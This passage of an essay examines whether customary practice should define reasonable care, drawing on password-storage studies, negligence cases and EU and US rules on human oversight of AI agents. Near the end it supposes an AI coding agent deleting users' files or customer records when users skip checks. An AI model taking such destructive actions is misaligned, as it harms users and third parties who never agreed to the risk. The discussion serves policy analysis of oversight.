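Professionals can also have unsafe habits in their own field. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues studied whether programmers protect their users' passwords. If a website stores the passwords themselves, anyone who steals the file can read them all. The website should store only hashes, made by adding some random data to each password and using a slow hashing method.

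In their first studies, the researchers asked computer science students to write the part of a website that registers new users. None of the students stored the passwords securely unless the instructions told them to. Many said afterwards that they would have stored them securely for a real company.

The researchers tested this excuse by hiring 43 freelance developers online for what appeared to be an ordinary job. Much like the students, the freelancers generally left out security unless the client asked for it. Some of those who were asked used methods that gave little protection, such as Base64, a way of rewriting text that anyone can instantly reverse.

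In a later study, developers at German companies did better than both groups, but they too stored passwords more securely when instructed to. Companies may have their own standards or code reviews, so the results do not show how often unprotected passwords reach real websites.

Explicitly asking for security did more than relying on the developers' own judgment, which suggests that many of them could have done the work but didn't consider it part of the job. A client can see whether registration works, but normally finds out how the passwords are stored only after a theft. The theft mainly harms the website's users, who had no say in how their passwords were stored. A standard based on what freelancers normally deliver would have allowed sites to store readable passwords.

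### What security experts do differently

If ordinary developers are poor models, security experts might be better ones. In 2015, Iulia Ion, Rob Reeder and Sunny Consolvo surveyed 231 security experts and 294 other internet users about their most important security practices. Among the experts, 35% mentioned installing software updates, compared with 2% of the non-experts. The non-experts mentioned antivirus software most often (42%, compared with 7% of the experts). Experts were also much more likely to use password managers.

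Karoline Busse and colleagues repeated the survey in 2019 with 75 mostly European experts and 288 non-experts. The experts' most common advice was largely the same, and the gap between the two groups was as wide as before.

The replication shows that the experts' views are stable and not limited to the first sample, but it doesn't show that those views are right, because neither survey measured whether the experts' accounts or computers were safer. Experts also read the same research and talk to one another, so their opinions are not independent.

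The experts did well on forced password changes. Changing passwords often was common among non-experts in 2015 but rare among experts, two years before NIST changed its advice. But many of the experts had probably heard of the research by then, and if so, their habits reflected the evidence rather than adding to it.

Non-experts may also need precautions that experts can safely skip. Antivirus software may add little for someone who recognizes suspicious attachments and installs every update quickly, but a person who does neither could end up worse off by copying experts who don't use it.

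A few studies have compared practices with outcomes. Louis DeKoven and colleagues spent six months monitoring about 15,000 computers on a university network for signs that attackers had taken them over. Several behaviors were associated with more break-ins, but few of the recommended practices were associated with fewer. The practices may still help, since people who take more risks online may also take more precautions.

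The evidence for requiring a second proof of identity, which experts also favored in 2015, is much stronger. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that it reduced the risk of someone taking over a business account by more than 99%, and by 98.6% among accounts whose passwords had leaked. Careful people may be more likely to turn the feature on, but that could hardly explain such a large reduction when attackers already had the passwords.

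### Learning from workarounds

Iacovos Kirlappos, Simon Parkin and Angela Sasse argued in 2014 that organizations can use the rules employees break to find out where security gets in the way of work. They analyzed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company and found that many who broke the rules still cared about security. When these employees thought they could not follow the official policy and still do their jobs, they devised their own protections. The researchers call this "shadow security" because managers and security staff usually don't see it.

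Suppose a company's approved system for sending confidential files takes a day to set up, and a customer needs a contract within an hour. One employee emails the contract without protection. Another locks it with a password before emailing it, and tells the customer the password by phone. Both broke the same rule, so a count of violations would treat them alike, but the second employee has shown that the official system is too slow and suggested a quicker way to get some of the same protection.

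Kirlappos and colleagues recommend that organizations learn from such workarounds instead of trying to eliminate them. This fits the history of forced password changes, which users evaded for years because of a real problem. Learning from workarounds also gives employees a reason to speak openly, which they are unlikely to do if they will be punished for it.

The interviews cannot show how secure the workarounds were, because employees described their own behavior and people tend to present their shortcuts as sensible. Employees also know the value of the files they handle better than they know how attackers work, as Kirlappos and colleagues recognize. A workaround can seem safe to one team and still cause trouble for another, as happened over Iraq, where fighter pilots did not know about the helicopter crews' habits.

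The company in the example should therefore test the second employee's method before approving it. Security staff could try to open a sample of the locked files and check how often people send the password in the same email as the file. If most people do, the method protects little, and the company should make the official system faster. If the passwords are strong and people nearly always share them by phone, the company could allow the method for ordinary contracts and keep the slower system for its most sensitive files.

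## How courts and regulators weigh customary practice

A company can test its employees' shortcuts before approving them, but a court usually learns of a shortcut only after it has hurt someone. In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Defendants have long answered that they did what everyone in their trade does.

The US Supreme Court considered this defense in the case of a railway brakeman named Behymer. In February 1899, at Big Sandy, Texas, a conductor sent him onto the icy roofs of some freight cars to release the brakes. The engine moved the cars and stopped suddenly. Behymer lost his balance, caught his trousers on a projecting nail, and fell between the cars. The railway wanted its liability to depend on whether the crew had handled the train in the usual way.

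In *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer* (1903), Justice Holmes upheld a verdict for an injured brakeman. He wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," but that the standard is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it. Holmes accepted that freight trains bump and jerk, and that workers ordinarily cannot complain about it. But because this crew knew that a man was standing on ice, the way crews stopped on ordinary days was weak evidence of how they should have stopped, and a jury could find that they had a duty to stop gently.

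### Tugs without working radios

In March 1928, the tugs Montrose and T.J. Hooper were each towing three coal barges north from Virginia. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, the last good shelter before New York, around midnight on March 8 in fair weather. A gale struck the next day, and each tug lost its last barge off New Jersey. Government forecasts, broadcast by radio twice a day, had predicted strengthening easterly winds. Both captains had brought their own radios, but neither set worked properly.

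In *The Tj Hooper* (1932), Hand held that the owner of the tugs was liable even if most of the trade did not supply radios, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Courts must ultimately decide what care requires, and some precautions are so important that even universal neglect does not excuse omitting them. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave crews warning of dangers they could not learn about in any other way.

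Four other tugs with similar tows had taken shelter at the breakwater. Three of their captains testified, and all had received forecasts. Hand valued their judgment as that of impartial experts, formed in the same circumstances and confirmed by what they did. Their behavior is good evidence because it depended on information about the hazard. The trial judge found that none of them would have stopped without the forecasts, and the captain of the Montrose said he would certainly have gone in if he had heard them. But the four decisions were not fully independent, since two of the captains admitted that seeing other tugs turn in had influenced them.

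Lawyers still disagree about what the custom was. Hand wrote that there was "no custom at all", because some tugs had radios and others did not. The trial judge, Coxe, had found in *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp* that carrying a radio was almost universal, after one captain testified that 90% of coastal tugs had one. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) recounts that the legal scholars William Landes, Richard Posner and Richard Epstein later reviewed the record and concluded that Hand got the facts wrong. If so, these tugs fell below the custom of their trade, and Hand did not need to discuss trades that lag.

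The two judges seem to have counted different things. Coxe counted tugs with a radio on board, and noted that many of the sets belonged to the captains, while Hand counted owners who supplied radios and found only one company that did. Captains therefore customarily carried radios even though owners did not customarily provide them. An appeal to the custom of developers who use AI agents is ambiguous in the same way, because what developers do on their own initiative can differ from what their employers provide or require.

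In a 1947 case, Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. In the earlier example, the check cost 8 cents and was worth $5 to everyone together, so a developer who skipped it would be negligent under this formula even if all other developers skipped it too. Hemel notes that courts rarely use the formula explicitly. They also rarely have such exact figures.

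### Why doctors set their own standard

For most of the twentieth century, American courts treated doctors differently, and a doctor who had followed professional custom was usually safe from a malpractice verdict. One reason was that jurors lack the training to judge a treatment. Courts also assumed that doctors, who owe loyalty to their patients, were less likely than tug owners to omit a precaution to save money. Patients cannot spell out the care they want, so courts assumed they expected the care doctors normally provide. Under New Jersey's model jury instructions, jurors still compare a doctor with the average physician and take the standard of care from expert witnesses.

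English law went further in deferring to customary practice. In 1954, John Bolam suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor had given without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether the relaxant was worth its own risks. At the 1957 trial, the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. This rule, the Bolam test, can protect a practice that only a minority follows. If the test applied to AI agents, a developer who watched an agent instead of approving its actions would have a defense once a responsible body of developers accepted watching as proper, even if nobody had measured how many hazards watchers catch.

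The House of Lords limited the test in 1997. Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old with breathing trouble, had suffered brain damage in a hospital after a doctor failed to come when called. The doctor said she would not have put in a breathing tube even if she had come, so the court had to decide whether that choice would have been negligent, and the expert witnesses disagreed. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, and that the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. He expected such rejections to be rare, and Patrick's family lost.

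Nearly all solicitors in Hong Kong completed mortgage loans by handing over the lender's money in return for a promise from the borrower's solicitor to send the documents later. In one case, the borrower's solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council held in 1984 that the lender's solicitors had been negligent despite following the general practice, because the risk was foreseeable and they could easily have avoided it.

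Requiring a logical basis helps expose habits that have survived only because nothing has gone wrong yet. It could also count against the kind of skill Polanyi described, which people cannot put into words. The nurses who recognized infections in newborns could not at first have given a court their reasons. A court could avoid penalizing such skill by accepting a measured record of success as a logical basis.

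### A cheap eye test

The best-known American decision to reject medical custom is *Helling v. Carey*. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) recounts how eye doctors did not screen a 32-year-old woman for glaucoma, which can destroy sight. Only about one in 25,000 people under 40 had glaucoma, so the profession did not routinely test them. In 1974, the Washington Supreme Court nevertheless held the doctors negligent. It cited Holmes and Hand, and described the test, which measures pressure inside the eye, as simple, inexpensive and harmless.

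The court gave little attention to false alarms. Suppose doctors test 25,000 people under 40, one of whom has glaucoma, and the test wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will then flag about 500 healthy people for each real case. They will all need further examinations, and some may receive years of unnecessary treatment. The test can also miss the disease, because some people with glaucoma have normal eye pressure.

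Later medical evidence only partly supports the court. A large randomized trial reported in 2002 that treating high eye pressure roughly halved the share of people who developed glaucoma within five years, from 9.5% to 4.4%, so finding high pressure early can help. But in 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against glaucoma screening even in adults aged 40 and over, who are at much higher risk than younger people.

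The court may also have been wrong about the custom. Experts for both sides testified that doctors did not routinely test younger patients, but a survey Jerry Wiley published in 1982 indicated that many eye doctors were already doing so before the decision. If so, the witnesses were wrong about their own colleagues' usual practice. Surveys and usage records may therefore be better evidence of custom than an expert's impression, though neither shows what is safe.

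Few courts followed *Helling*. Washington's legislature tried to restore the old standard in 1975, but the state's highest court decided in 1979 that the *Helling* principle still applied.

### The new American restatement

The American Law Institute, a private organization of judges, professors and lawyers, publishes "restatements", which summarize areas of law and propose rules for courts to adopt. In May 2024, it approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Its previous standard was the skill and knowledge that members of the profession "normally" possess. According to *Medical Malpractice* (Kaye and Appelbaum, 2025), the new standard is "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances.

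So the test has moved from what doctors normally do to what they regard as competent. The two can differ, because doctors may know that their colleagues are falling short, as they did with the catheter precautions. Under the restatement, it is then "no defense that many other providers render similarly deficient care". Kaye and Appelbaum also point to the delay between good evidence for a treatment and its general use, which people commonly put at 17 years.

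The restatement also covers cases with no clear custom, emergencies that make the usual standard irrelevant, and doctors who reasonably depart from custom, perhaps by trying a promising treatment when the standard ones have failed. It does not go as far as *Helling*, which one of its comments calls "anomalous". Juries will still learn from expert witnesses what the profession considers competent, so they cannot simply impose their own view of what a cheap test is worth. A mistaken belief shared by the whole profession could persist under this standard, as many did until the trials that overturned medical customs.

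Doctors can cite an authoritative practice guideline in their defense, but patients cannot use a departure from one to prove negligence. Guidelines go out of date and may not fit an unusual patient. A similar rule for AI agents would protect users who follow a recognized oversight procedure, without treating each departure as carelessness. However, it would also protect users who follow a bad procedure. For years, an organization could have defended forced password changes by pointing to official advice.

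The restatement is not yet law anywhere by itself, because courts or legislatures in each state have to adopt it. In August 2026, the American Law Institute's *Torts* project page listed drafting as complete and the official text as still in preparation. Until that text is published, the approved drafts are the institute's official position. The US Supreme Court has cited the restatement in *Chiles v. Salazar*, but that was a free speech case about conversion therapy. By one scholar's count, about 40% of states already used some form of reasonable-care language. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson, King and colleagues (2025) expect many courts to keep relying on prevailing practice for now.

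### When the market can set a standard

Economists of law have a different reason for deferring to custom. Landes and Posner argue that if a safety device is worth more to customers than it costs, a seller can profit by installing it and charging more. Such devices should therefore become customary without judges requiring them.

As a judge, Posner explained the limits of this argument in *Rodi Yachts Incorporated v. National Marine Incorporated* (1993). A barge had broken loose from a dock on a Chicago canal and hit another dock and two boats, causing just over $100,000 in damage. By custom, a barge's owner tied it up securely and the dock's operator inspected the ropes from time to time. This operator received a barge only about once a year and had no staff who could inspect one, and nobody checked the ropes for nearly five days.

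The owners of the damaged boats and dock had no dealings with the barge owner or the dock operator. Companies in the trade had no commercial reason to consider such owners' losses, so their customary precautions might have been too weak, and following custom would be no defense against the owners' claims. But the barge owner and the dock operator worked together for the same customers, and both could have to pay for an accident, so they had good reason to divide the precautions sensibly. Posner told the lower court to decide how much each owed by looking mainly at which of them had departed from custom.

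Posner also thought the barge owner could rely on the dock operator's inspections unless the operator warned that it would not inspect. He imagined that a 20-cent phone call might have led the owner to add another rope. Likewise, a developer who stops reading an agent's commands because the company has backups should tell the person who runs the backups.

Hemel accepts much of the economic argument but sees a gap in it, because somebody has to find out whether a precaution works. In his example, a radio costs 7 and expected losses without one are 10. The radio will reduce those losses by either 9 or 1, with equal probability, and it costs 2 to find out which.

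| What one tug owner does | Research | Radio | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Installs a radio without research | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Does research, then installs a radio only if it helps a lot | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 11 |

Doing nothing is cheapest for a single owner. But the research would save each owner 1 on average, before subtracting the cost of the research, so it would be worth 100 to a trade with 100 tugs. No owner wants to pay for it when the others can use the result for free. The whole trade may then go without radios, even if everyone is rational and customers bear the losses. A lawsuit can help produce the missing research, because the large sum at stake gives both sides a reason to investigate, but many lawsuits settle before they produce any public finding.

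If an AI agent often destroyed its users' own files, those users could switch to a competitor, so vendors face some market pressure to protect them. But when a user skips checks and the agent deletes customer records or stops a colleague's work, the people harmed have usually had no chance to bargain with the user over how closely to watch the agent. They are more like Posner's strangers, so the user's custom of skipping checks deserves little deference for those harms.

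The policy of a user's employer deserves somewhat more deference, because the employer deals with the customers and may have to compensate them. But customers can punish poor oversight by leaving only if they are able to notice it. Software developers also lack a doctor's claim to deference, since American courts have mostly declined to recognize a separate kind of malpractice for computer work.

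The research problem Hemel describes is less severe for coding agents than for tugs. No individual user would hire 1,053 testers to learn how well people read permission prompts, but Anthropic could, because it sells to so many users. Hemel notes that a large firm in a concentrated industry has more reason to pay for such knowledge. Such a firm can also choose which results to publish.

### What AI oversight rules take from practice

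Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight for AI. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so it usually does not apply to an ordinary coding agent. It also does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Providers must comply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

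Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures suited to its risks, autonomy and setting. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely, but there is no general requirement that they approve each action. These rules are close to Anthropic's February recommendation that rules should require the ability to monitor and intervene, without prescribing how people interact with the agent.

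The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border authorities can be exempt. The person harmed by a false match is a stranger to the operator, so the operator's own habits would be a poor guide here. If each checker independently caught half of the false matches, two would catch 75%. They would catch fewer if both tended to trust the machine, and Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that this bias affects teams as well as individuals.

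Article 14 also requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This addresses a problem that an argument from users' habits can miss, but awareness is a weak remedy. The same review concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew about security incidents approved actions more loosely than those who did not. The article also sets no minimum detection rate. Being able to intervene does not ensure that anyone will do so in time, as in the San Antonio crash, where the driver could have taken over at any moment.

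European data protection law puts more weight on what people do. It restricts important decisions that a machine makes without human involvement, such as refusing someone a loan. Under regulators' 2018 guidance, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the result. Someone who routinely applies the computer's output without influencing it does not count. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In that case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

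Officials also draw inferences from behavior, but they take habitual agreement as a sign that the person may not really be checking. However, a bank clerk who accepts every score may still have checked them all, just as users may have checked each permission prompt despite a 97% approval rate.

American guidance leaves more to each organization. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, advises organizations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, but doesn't specify what a person must do. Anthropic's objection to mandatory approval therefore applies mostly to rules that governments might adopt, such as the approval gates CCC and CRA proposed for AI-written contributions, and less to existing general rules.

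Custom may still influence the European rules through technical standards. The AI Act requires providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and a provider that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. European standards bodies fell behind schedule in writing them, which was one reason the duties were postponed. Many members of the drafting committees come from companies that make or use AI. If they write down what leading companies already do, an untested custom could acquire legal force.
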